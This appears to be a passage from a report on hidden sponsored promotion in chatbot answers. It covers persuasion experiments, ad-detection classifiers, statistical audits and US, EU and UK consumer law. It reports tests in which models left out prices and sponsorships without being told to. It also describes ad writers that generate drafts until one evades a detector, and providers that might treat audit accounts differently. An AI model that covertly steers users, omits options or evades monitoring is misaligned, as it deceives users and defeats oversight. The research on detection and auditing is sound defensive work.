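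When people read a chatbot's written answer, their eyes typically rest on a word for about a fifth to a quarter of a second, roughly ten times as long as Karremans's flashes, and they can reread it. Nothing masks the word either, whereas in the experiment the letters that followed the brand name masked it. A chatbot's app could flash a hidden word, since an ordinary screen can show an image for as little as 17 thousandths of a second. But the app's programmers would have to build this in, and a screen recording could expose it. European Union law also restricts subliminal techniques.

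### What comes closest in a chatbot

Omission is probably the closest that written answers come to persuasion below awareness, because a reader can't see a product that the answer leaves out. The experiments with selected facts show that one-sided information changes opinions, and the flight-booking tests show that models leave out prices and sponsorships without being told to. But unlike Karremans's participants, who couldn't question a word they had never noticed, a reader can still ask what else is available.

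The order in which a model receives text can influence its answer. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* found that models' summaries favoured text from early in the input about 10% of the time. A seller whose page came first might get more attention in the answer, and the user would never see the order of the pages. Order on the user's screen seems to matter less. In the e-book experiment, putting sponsored books first on the search page raised their share only slightly above chance.

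The evidence on tone is weaker. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people made 2,400 judgements about claims that a model had reworded to sound, for example, more emotional or authoritative. The wording affected how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones. Differences of this size would arise by chance about one time in 26, so the finding needs repeating.

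A writing assistant can put its slant into the user's own sentences. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, 2,582 people took part in two experiments on writing about social issues. When an assistant suggested biased ways to continue their text, the attitudes they later reported moved towards the assistant's position. A shopping assistant could similarly complete a runner's sentence "I'm looking for a shoe that is" with "well cushioned", and the runner might come to think of cushioning as their own requirement. This is conjecture, because the experiments didn't cover products.

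Hidden signals can also come from the user's body. Wei, Qu and colleagues (*Sensed but Not Told*, 2026) had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets and argue with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo. Each person had four conversations, and in two of them the model received their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers disclosed the sensing halfway through, so it was secret in only one of those two. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. Before the disclosure, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received the measurements.

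The experiment doesn't show that the body signals caused this. The model received the measurements along with instructions to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and the researchers removed both in the other conversations. The instructions alone might have made it more persuasive. It also asked fewer questions when the sensing was on. The participants heard every word it said, so even the secret sensing was not subliminal influence in the strict sense.

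Pictures and sound can carry signals that people don't consciously notice. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs to make image-recognition software mislabel them, for instance as a cat. When people had to say which of two altered photographs looked more like a cat, they picked the one with the cat signal more often than chance, though neither showed a cat. A company could in theory use the same method to make a generated picture feel slightly more like its brand. No experiment appears to have shown that such a signal can sell a product, and a small bias in a forced choice is weak evidence that it would affect what people buy.

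In 1991, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues ran the best-known test of hidden speech. They gave 237 volunteers commercial tapes with inaudible messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem, and swapped the labels on half of the tapes. The messages themselves had no effect, but more than a third of the listeners believed they had improved in whichever of the two was on the label.

Some hidden signals influence the model but look innocent to the user. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which replacing words in a prompt with synonyms changed how often the model mentioned a chosen concept by as much as 78%. Someone who copies a prompt from a website can read every word and have no reason to suspect that "suggest" was chosen over "recommend" to influence the answer.

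### How much survives outside the laboratory

Most advertising has small effects. In a 2021 study of television advertising for 288 brands of consumer goods, Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman found much weaker effects on sales than earlier studies had reported, and no clear effect for many brands. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on recent experiments, reports that the average persuasive effect of a US political campaign is often zero. But a television advert interrupts people who mostly want something else, whereas a chatbot can advise someone who has just asked what to buy. The e-book experiment found a much larger effect in that situation, though only for a cheap product.

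Laboratory effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. This matters much more for an election that is weeks away than for a purchase, because the runner can order the shoes before the effect wears off. Participants were also paid to have the conversation. They typically exchanged seven messages when two would have been enough, but people outside a survey may not want a long, fact-filled discussion of politics, though they may well want one about a purchase they are already planning.

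Sceptics argue that people learn to resist a chatbot that misleads them. In the quiz experiment, Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each question. At that rate, its lead would be roughly 4 points by the tenth question. The lead shrank mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time once they had stayed confident of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

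People may also discount a seller because it is a machine. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which telling customers that the seller was an AI cut purchases by more than 79%. That experiment was run before ChatGPT, when far fewer people were used to asking a machine for advice. The participants in Google DeepMind's study knew they were talking to an AI, and they became more willing to follow its advice over the five days.

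The quiz takers grew more sceptical partly because Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time and they knew enough to catch some of its mistakes. An ad-funded chatbot could answer almost every question honestly and favour a sponsor in only a few, and a shopper would find that bias much harder to catch. For example, a runner whose new shoes are comfortable has no way of knowing that a cheaper pair would have been just as good.

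## How hidden promotion can be detected and audited

A user can't tell from one answer whether a sponsor shaped it. A trained program may detect advertising language, and a tester who collects enough answers may find a brand that comes up too often. Proving that somebody paid for the promotion usually requires access to the provider's records.

### Classifiers that read a single answer

Ordinary ad blockers mostly stop web pages from contacting advertising servers. An ad in a chatbot's answer arrives in the same text as the advice, so a blocker has to recognise it from the wording. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers for this, which are small language models that estimate how likely a text is to contain an ad.

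The researchers had no real in-answer ads for training their classifiers, so they generated some. They sent 4,868 search phrases on ten commercial subjects to the chatbots Microsoft Copilot and YouChat, and kept 11,303 answers. They then used GPT-4 to produce 6,041 versions of these answers with an ad in one sentence. They trained the classifiers on pairs of neighbouring sentences, some with an ad and some without.

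The best classifier found 97% of the ads (its recall), and 98% of its alarms were correct (its precision). GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, had a recall of 77% and a precision of 48%. But many of the GPT-4 alarms counted as false were debatable. When three people judged 50 of them, the majority saw advertising in 26, because the chatbots had already picked up sales language from company websites. Detecting that language doesn't show whether anyone paid for it, and a classifier may miss a paid recommendation written in plain words.

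The high scores also depended on patterns in GPT-4's writing, such as introducing 399 of the ads with "for those who". *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams built detectors with the 2024 collection and then tested them on 6,748 new answers, whose ads were written by several other models. When the organisers retrained one of the 2024 classifiers and tested it on the new answers, its precision was 73%, down from the original 99%, and its recall was 48%, down from 91%. The winning detector, which *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) describes, reached 79% precision and 76% recall. A classifier that the organisers trained on the new collection scored 95% and 98%, so the older detectors did worse because they had learned signs that did not carry over to the new ads, not because those ads were especially hard to find.

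Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. They trained detectors on a collection of 44,727 answers, 13,996 of which contained ads, and then had models rewrite the test ads in different styles. An overt, emotional ad praises a product openly and appeals to feelings. A covert, rational ad slips the product in with a practical reason. The instructions for the covert, rational style banned giveaway openings such as "consider" and "for those".

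| Detector | Precision, original ads | Recall, original ads | Recall, overt emotional ads | Recall, covert rational ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, which looks for telltale words | 88% | 91% | 71% | 43% |
| MPNet, which reads pairs of sentences | 99% | 93% | 95% | 59% |
| ModernBERT, which reads pairs of sentences | 96% | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| ModernBERT, which labels each token | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

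The last two columns show results for ads written by newer models. The detector in the bottom row processes the whole answer and labels each token as part of an ad or not. It found at least 98.8% of the ads in every style.

That result is impressive, but every ad in the test was added to a finished answer, and every ad-free answer was an unedited original. The detector may therefore have learned partly to recognise added text, whether or not it is advertising. Heineking and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested answers in which advertisers influence the wording from the start, as in the token auctions.

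Even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms if ads are rare. In this test, 31% of the answers contained an ad, and the best detector wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 that did not. Suppose only one answer in a thousand contained an ad. Among a million answers, the detector would find nearly all of the 1,000 ads but also flag about 2,300 ordinary answers, so only about 30% of its alarms would be correct. Its alarms would be reliable enough for choosing which answers to investigate, but not for accusing a company.

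### Removing the ad

A blocker also has to find exactly where the ad begins and ends. The best detector was much worse at this. It marked 82% of the product names, advertisers and other advertising phrases exactly right in the original ads, and 69% in covert, rational ads by newer models. A blocker that relied on it would sometimes leave part of the ad behind or delete some of the advice.

In Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, a contest for researchers, entrants decide whether an answer contains an ad, locate the ad and rewrite the answer without it. People then rate the result from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and correctness, and a language model rates it from 0 to 1. No published results appear to show how well the removal works.

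In the organisers' example, a user asks for a cheap cold-brew coffee maker, and the answer ends with three sentences that lead up to and promote a tea bottle. A blocker can delete those sentences. Removing the ad would be harder in the sentence that combined a recommendation of *The Help* with a processor ad. And if a sponsor has paid to keep a cheaper shoe out of the answer, a blocker can't fix that by deleting text.

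### The contest between advertisers and detectors

Advertisers can use a detector to make their ads harder to detect. Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *TeamCMU at Touché*, built an ad writer and a series of detectors. Their first detector was about 98% accurate on answers like those in its training data, but it caught only 35% of the ads that their own system wrote. After they trained it on a wider range of ads and on neutral product descriptions, it caught 92%. When the ad writer then produced ten versions of each answer and used the one that the detector rated least suspicious, the detector caught only 50%.

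The number of drafts alone explains most of that drop. If 8% of drafts escape detection and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten escapes is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The real drafts resembled one another, which is probably why the actual figure was slightly lower. An advertiser needs to get only one draft past the detector and can easily generate more.

But an ad that evades one detector may not evade another. In the contest, the organisers' classifier, which the team could not consult, caught 86% of the team's ads. The most evasive entry, from a team that had trained a model to write fluent, inconspicuous ads, escaped detection 28% of the time. A regulator could keep its detector secret and retrain it regularly, but advertisers can download a blocker made for people's phones and test their ads against it. Phones may also lack the computing power to run the best detectors,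 and the lightweight random forest lost the most recall when the style changed.

People who are looking for ads can spot many that software misses. Schmidt and colleagues gave their three judges 50 ads that GPT-4 had overlooked, and the judges missed only three. However, most people who ask a chatbot for advice are not looking for ads, and few participants in the e-book experiment noticed the promotion.

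### Comparing many answers

A tester can also look for the influence itself by asking two versions of the chatbot the same question many times and comparing how often Brand A appears in the answers. One version has the suspected influence, and the other, without it, provides the counterfactual baseline.

The number of answers needed from each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

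Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates with and without the influence. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two rates are the same. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference the size of the one between p₁ and p₂. For rates of 25% and 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 answers from each version.

| Rate without the influence | Rate with it | Answers needed from each version |
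|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | about 25,550 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 20% | 50% | about 36 |

A tester therefore needs few answers to detect a strong sponsor instruction but a great many to detect a slight preference. These numbers also apply only if the tester already suspects Brand A. Someone who checked 100 brands at the 5% level would find about five apparent favourites by chance. To tell 25% from 20% while keeping the risk of any false alarm across all 100 brands to 5%, they would need about 2,600 answers from each version.

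Repeating one question a thousand times shows only how the chatbot answers that question. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked three AI search systems 80 shopping questions, ten times in each of several settings, for a total of 19,200 answers. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole questions instead of single answers, so that ten similar replies to one question didn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

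### Why outsiders usually lack a baseline

A provider can switch off a sponsor instruction and ask again. Outsiders can't, so they can only look for brands that appear suspiciously often. *Distill to Detect* (2026) includes instructions for an AI auditor that does this. The auditor asks very short questions, such as "Pick one", each in a fresh conversation because earlier messages can mask a subtle bias. After 15 to 20 answers, it looks for anything that comes up far more often than expected by chance.

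A chatbot may mention a brand often only because the brand is famous. Monaco and colleagues found that the most popular fifth of 1,176 brands received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many citations as the average brand. The study involved no sponsors, and the bias was already present when the models answered without searching the web. In a second experiment, models ranked a product page lower when the researchers replaced the real brand with an invented one and kept the rest of the content the same. An outsider can use this kind of swap to measure how much a brand's name matters, but not to tell whether the preference came from payment or from the training text.

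Another possible baseline is the API, the ad-free connection through which software developers use a model. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) tested how closely its answers match those on the consumer websites. They sent 117 real shopping questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and, a fraction of a second after each answer, to the matching API. On average, the website and API answers had only 12.0% of their source websites in common for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between runs. The ChatGPT website also didn't show which model was answering logged-out users, so the API may have run a different one. A tester who found more mentions of a brand on the website than through the API therefore couldn't conclude that advertising was the cause.

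Model updates make it harder to detect hidden promotion by comparing answers over time. If Brand A appears in 20% of answers in May and 25% in July, the cause could be a new sponsor, a new model or a good review that the chatbot has started to cite. Rival brands can serve as a rough control, since a new model might favour all well-known brands. The control is imperfect because a sponsor's gain may come at its rivals' expense.

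Personalisation can hide influence from a tester completely. Suppose a sponsor's campaign raises Brand A's rate from 20% to 50%, but only for the tenth of users who have mentioned an injury. The average across all users rises to just 23%. A tester would need about 2,900 answers in each group to tell 23% from 20%, but only 36 if they knew whom the campaign targeted. Fresh accounts keep personal history out of the comparison, but they may never receive the targeted answers. Invented users with different backgrounds, as in the study of ChatGPT's separate ads, help only if the researchers guess the right traits.

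Ordinary users can run a crude check by asking a chatbot for a recommendation and then for the neutral table that Maier and colleagues tested. If the top choice changes, the first recommendation is worth checking, but a single change proves little because chatbot answers vary anyway.

### Inspecting prompts, logs and contracts

An auditor with access to the provider's systems could look beyond the chatbot's answers, starting with the system prompt, which would reveal a sponsor instruction like the one in the flight-booking tests. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI published those of its chatbot Grok in 2025. Readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. The published prompts also don't include those that other businesses write when they build an assistant on the same model.

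Logs can show what went into an answer, including the full prompt, the documents the system fetched, their ranking scores and any tools it called. A paid boost to a shoe company's page would appear in these logs but not in the system prompt. Qiu and Mei note that outside auditors usually can't inspect the ranking scores. Outsiders get only part of the record. ChatGPT's API reports the pages that a search returned as well as those the answer cited, while Gemini's reports only the sources it used. Full logs also contain private conversations. An auditor could avoid these by requesting logs only for its own test accounts, but a provider that recognised those accounts could treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran differently when their software detected an emissions test.

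Training can make a model favour sponsors without leaving anything suspicious in the prompt or the logs. If a provider rewarded a model for replies that led to purchases, an auditor would need to see what the training rewarded, the data behind it, and records of how the provider chose between versions of the model.

Advertising contracts would show what the sponsor thought it was buying. A price per click probably means a separate ad or a link. Qiu and Mei suggest that sponsors might pay a regular fee for framing, a commission for a completed action, and a long-term fee tied to surveys of brand preference. A contract could therefore reveal the kinds of influence that are hardest to find in the text, but it wouldn't reveal whether a provider favours its own products.

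Providers mostly publish descriptions and promises instead of such records. According to Qiu and Mei's May 2026 review, Perplexity states on its help page that advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. Meta's official pages describe its assistant's shopping help but don't disclose whether advertisers can pay for a place in the answers. More access may come in the European Union, which designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, this subjects ChatGPT to independent audits and to rules on data access for researchers.

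The most useful audit may be an experiment in which the provider runs a random sample of past requests twice through the same version of the model, with the same memory of the user, once with all commercial inputs and once without. This would supply the missing baseline and rule out model updates and personalisation as causes of any difference between the answers. The auditor would still have to check that all commercial inputs had been removed from the second run. Removing them also would not remove a preference that the model acquired in training. To detect that, the auditor would need to compare the model with an earlier version or one trained without the commercial reward.

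### Which kinds of influence each method can find

The methods work best for the most visible of the four levels of influence.

| Influence | Classifier | Comparison of answers | Internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a product | Finds promotional wording | Count mentions of the brand | Sponsor instructions and ad logs |
| Framing the subject | Misses neutral wording and omissions | Count topics, warnings and missing products | Ranking scores, training rewards and contracts |
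| Redirecting the user | May flag a pushy invitation | Count the shops and links suggested | Tool logs and commissions |
| Shaping preferences | Finds nothing unusual in most answers | Follow two groups of users for months | Stored memories and long-term contracts |

Omissions are harder to find than product names because the tester has no exact word to search for. Qiu and Mei point out that the usual measures of answer quality detect false statements but not missing alternatives. A tester who suspects that a particular product is being left out can compare answers with and without the sponsor. If a cheap shoe appears in 30% of answers without the sponsor and 10% with it, about 60 answers from each version are enough to detect the difference. But a tester who doesn't suspect that shoe has to check every plausible alternative, and with 200 shoes, about ten would seem to gain or lose mentions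 by chance at the 5% significance level.

Redirection is harder to judge from the text, because a link to a shop may be what the user needs. When an agent does the shopping, its tool logs can be more informative than its answer, because they show whether it searched several shops or only the one that pays a commission.

To detect long-term shaping, researchers have to sample people instead of answers. Suppose a year of chats raises the share of users who prefer Brand A from 20% to 25%. Researchers would need to follow about 1,090 people in each of two groups for the whole year to detect that change. That is about 2,200 people in all, fewer than the 3,200 or so in the eight-week experiment on political views, so the study is feasible. But only the provider of a commercial chatbot can switch off the influence for one group, as the study requires.

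## The law on hidden advertising

A company that sold hidden ads in a chatbot's answers would probably break the law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, which all prohibit advertising disguised as something else. But these rules predate chatbots, and they work best when the sponsor has paid for something visible, such as a mention of its product by name.

Suppose Brand A pays to be promoted when a beginner asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy. The promotion could be a labelled card below the answer, or an unlabelled sentence recommending Brand A's shoe within the answer. A sponsor instruction could also make the model present cushioning as essential. That would help Brand A, which dominates the market for cushioned shoes, even if the answer never named it. The table gives the likely result under each law.

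| Law | Labelled card | Unlabelled paid mention | Tilted answer that names no brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: FTC Act, section 5 | Legal if the label is clear | Deceptive | Probably deceptive, but hard to prove |
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Legal if the label is clear | Prohibited | Probably a misleading omission |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Public ad archive from January 2027 | Archive, if it counts as an ad | Risk assessment only |
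| EU: AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Legal | Rarely harmful enough to be banned | Rarely harmful enough to be banned |
| UK: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Legal if the label is clear | Prohibited | Probably a misleading omission |

### The United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In December 2015, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out how this applies to disguised ads in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016). An ad's format is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about what the ad is or who is behind it, and this is likely to affect what they do. The FTC looks at the overall impression, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough.

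The labelled card passes this test if people notice the label and understand it. In a separate guide for businesses, FTC staff recommend plain terms such as "Ad" and warn that readers may take "Sponsored by X" to mean that X funded the content without influencing it. That misunderstanding is less likely with a separate card that contains only the ad.

An undisclosed paid mention in a chatbot's answer is almost certainly deceptive. A disguised ad is deceptive even if every claim in it is true. FTC staff told search engines in 2002 to disclose paid results, because people expect a search engine to rank results by impartial criteria, and the FTC adopted this view in its policy statement. People have at least as much reason to expect impartiality from a chatbot that gives them advice.

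Disclosing the payment later doesn't solve the problem. In a 1976 case about encyclopedia salespeople who had posed as surveyors, the FTC ordered the company's representatives to show a card stating their purpose before they entered a home. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that discloses a sponsorship only when the user asks does so too late.

In *The Luring Test*, a 2023 post on the FTC's business blog, the agency lawyer Michael Atleson wrote that generative AI output should clearly separate paid from unpaid content, and that people should know if a chatbot is steering them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The post has no legal force, but it mostly applied existing FTC policy to a new product.

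The FTC's endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, could lead to the same result. An endorser must disclose a connection to the seller if the audience wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. The guides describe an endorser as an individual, group or institution. A chatbot is none of these, but the company that runs it could count as an institution whose opinion the answer appears to express.

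The tilted answer is harder to classify, because the FTC's policy covers only commercial speech and advice about cushioning may look like general information. But speech can be commercial without naming a brand. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the US Supreme Court observed that a company with enough control of a market may be able to promote its product without mentioning the brand, and Brand A is in that position. The FTC's policy statement also treats claims about a whole category of products, and claims that disparage a competitor's product, as product claims. The agency would therefore have a good argument if it could show that Brand A had paid.

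The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It normally has to obtain an order first, and can seek penalties only if the company breaks that order. Those penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. The agency's AI cases in 2025 included DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", and Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Both concerned exaggerated claims about AI products rather than ads in answers. In December 2025 the FTC also withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. But no large service is known to sell unlabelled mentions, so the agency has had no obvious case to bring.

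States have their own deception laws, and many let consumers sue. Under a more specific law that Utah passed in 2025, a mental health chatbot may promote a product in conversation only if it clearly identifies the ad and discloses any sponsorship or business relationship. The company also generally may not use what people type to choose or tailor the ads. OpenAI matches ChatGPT's separate ads to the current chat, which would probably conflict with such a rule if it applied to general chatbots.

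NYU Stern suggests building on SB 942, a California law on AI transparency. That law is meant to show when AI made an image, video or recording. It doesn't cover text or require anyone to disclose who paid for a recommendation.

### European consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show that they affected anybody's decision. One entry prohibits paid promotion in "editorial content in the media" if the content doesn't make the payment clear. Another, added in 2019, prohibits providing search results without disclosing paid ads or payment for a higher ranking.

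The paid mention probably breaks the rule on search results. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology is used to present them, and an answer that puts Brand A's shoe ahead of its rivals makes it more prominent. Payment can also be indirect, so if a shop agreed to a higher commission for a better position, the chatbot's operator would have to disclose that, even if the shop never bought anything called an ad. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer counts as editorial content in the media.

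The tilted answer doesn't rank any product, so an authority would probably have to rely on the directive's general rule on misleading omissions. Under this rule, a trader may not hide the commercial purpose of a practice if this is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice has held that such decisions include entering a shop, so clicking through to a shoe seller's website would presumably count as well.

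### The Digital Services Act

ChatGPT falls under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), but apparently not under its rule on ad labels. Article 26 of the DSA, which applies only to platforms, requires a clear label on every ad, along with the names of the advertiser and the payer and the main reasons the user is seeing it. In August, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a class for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Reddit and Roblox, designated on the same day, are platforms instead because their users can spread content to the public.

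An older law, the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, fills part of this gap. It requires that advertising in an online service be clearly identifiable, along with the company behind it. The labelled card would satisfy this rule if it named the advertiser, and the paid mention would violate it. But the directive doesn't require a service to explain its targeting.

OpenAI's additional duties under the DSA begin in January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the company will have to include its advertising system in a risk assessment and publish an archive of its ads. A researcher could then look up when Brand A's labelled cards ran and how many people they reached.

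The archive suits ads with fixed text. It could record a paid mention if OpenAI accepted that the mention was an ad, but the wording would differ between answers. For the tilted answer, the only text to file would be the whole answer, which might contain details of the runner's injury. The risk assessment is more promising, because OpenAI must consider how the design of its service could harm users' wellbeing or fundamental rights, which include consumer protection. However, the company carries out the assessment itself.

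It also isn't settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, but ChatGPT doesn't search the web for every answer. They argue that the ordinary chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't count, the runner's protection under the DSA could depend on whether ChatGPT searched the web for its answer.

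### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is often described as a ban on subliminal AI. It has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if all of these conditions are met:

- The AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
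- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

**The technique.** A written answer is not subliminal in the usual sense. The Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, give examples such as images flashed too briefly to notice and sounds too quiet to hear. The final law also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, which the draft used by Bermúdez and colleagues did not, so how broadly a court defines "subliminal" now matters much less. The paid mention could count as deceptive because it presents an ad as impartial advice. The tilted answer could count as manipulative if the sponsor instruction was meant to get around the user's judgement.

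On distortion, the guidelines draw on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which also refers to material distortion of consumers' behaviour. The e-book experiment suggests that a chatbot told to persuade can materially distort what consumers do, though one that only mentions a product may have much less effect.

**The harm.** Most covert product promotion probably does too little harm to meet the law's threshold. The preamble describes the relevant harms as sufficiently important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Paying $3 too much for running shoes or ending up with a slightly disappointing novel is hardly significant harm.

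Some of the flight and loan tests come closer. The more expensive flight cost about $750 more, a serious loss for a customer who has only $1,000. A payday loan could do lasting damage to someone who has just gambled away their savings. The neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), might also apply. It covers AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. It has the same harm threshold but doesn't require a hidden technique.

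A regulator could also add up small losses. The article mentions harm to a "group of persons", and the guidelines treat scale as relevant. If a million runners each paid $3 too much, they would lose $3 million together. But no single runner would be much worse off, and a court might decide that many trivial losses do not amount to significant harm. If the court did accept the combined loss as significant, the ban could cover almost any successful hidden campaign on a large chatbot, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

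The preamble also states that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with the law. This does not protect hidden ads, because they already violate consumer law. But hidden ads can still fall outside the AI Act's ban, which has a threshold for significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold, so it is more useful against hidden ads for ordinary products.

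The ban may matter more once chatbots spend people's money, because an agent can make a large purchase, or repeat a bad one every month, before its user notices. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the EU's AI Act help desk has confirmed that the bans on manipulation and exploitation may be relevant to the design of agents.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a new consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, while keeping the directive's main rules and its list of banned practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force.

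The change would let the Commission investigate some cross-border violations itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal would also prohibit any trader from designing an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA has a similar rule, but only for platforms. The new rule might apply to the tilted answer if the wording of a chatbot's answer counts as part of its "interface".

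The clearest rule on paid recommendations is in Article 26, which covers software agents that can make contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), customers would choose on first use whether to confirm every purchase, only certain purchases or none. But if the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the customer chose.

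Suppose the runner tells an agent to buy shoes for up to $120 without asking. An agent funded by subscriptions could order them, but one that earns a commission from the shop would have to reveal the commission and wait for approval. This gives providers a reason to avoid commissions, because customers may prefer an agent that doesn't keep interrupting them.

Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the law professor Christoph Busch, whose research the Commission used, sees the disclosure rule as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents". The rule applies even if the user approves every purchase. But it doesn't seem to cover a chatbot that only recommends shoes and lets the runner buy them, which is how most people have used chatbots so far. For those answers, the proposal relies mainly on the directive's existing rules.

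Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far or not far enough. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) presents a technology trade association's objection that much of it duplicates current law. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. Under Article 26, for example, a customer who is told about a commission still has to work out whether it affected the choice.

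### The United Kingdom

British law was originally based on the EU directive and has much the same effect. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits unmarked paid promotion in editorial content and treats hidden commercial intent as a misleading omission. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court first. The advertising industry's code also requires ads to be obviously identifiable.

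A business is responsible for what its AI agent tells customers, as the law firm Cripps explains in *Agentic AI and consumers*. The CMA has published guidance on such agents. According to the website Shadow AI Watch, it asks businesses whose agents make recommendations to disclose whether commercial relationships influence those recommendations. That wording would fit a tilted answer better than a rule about ads, because it applies even when the answer names no product.

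### What the rules leave unclear

**When an answer that names no product counts as an ad.** American law addresses this question for a company that dominates its market, but Brand A might have only a third of the market for cushioned shoes. Brand A could still gain from an answer slanted toward cushioned shoes, yet a court might find the link between the words and the product too loose to call the answer an ad. In the EU, DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposed widening the legal term "commercial practices" to cover every influence that consumers encounter online. This would cover the slanted answer, along with a great deal of harmless design.

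Rules on accuracy don't help either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that regulators who focus on false statements can miss distortions that pass every factual check. An answer that makes ten true points in favour of cushioning would be such a distortion.

**Who the advertiser is.** Brand A pays, the provider collects the money and the model generates the text. A shop that built its assistant on the model may have added the sponsor instruction. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *RLvS*, a case about unmarked paid articles, that the directive's rule on editorial content didn't itself require newspaper publishers to label them. A chatbot provider could try the same defence. That defence would be weaker under the rule on search results, which applies to whoever provides the results.

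The token auctions described earlier make responsibility harder to assign. In the practical version of one design, a losing advertiser can influence several words and pay nothing, so it is difficult to call that company a sponsor despite its influence.

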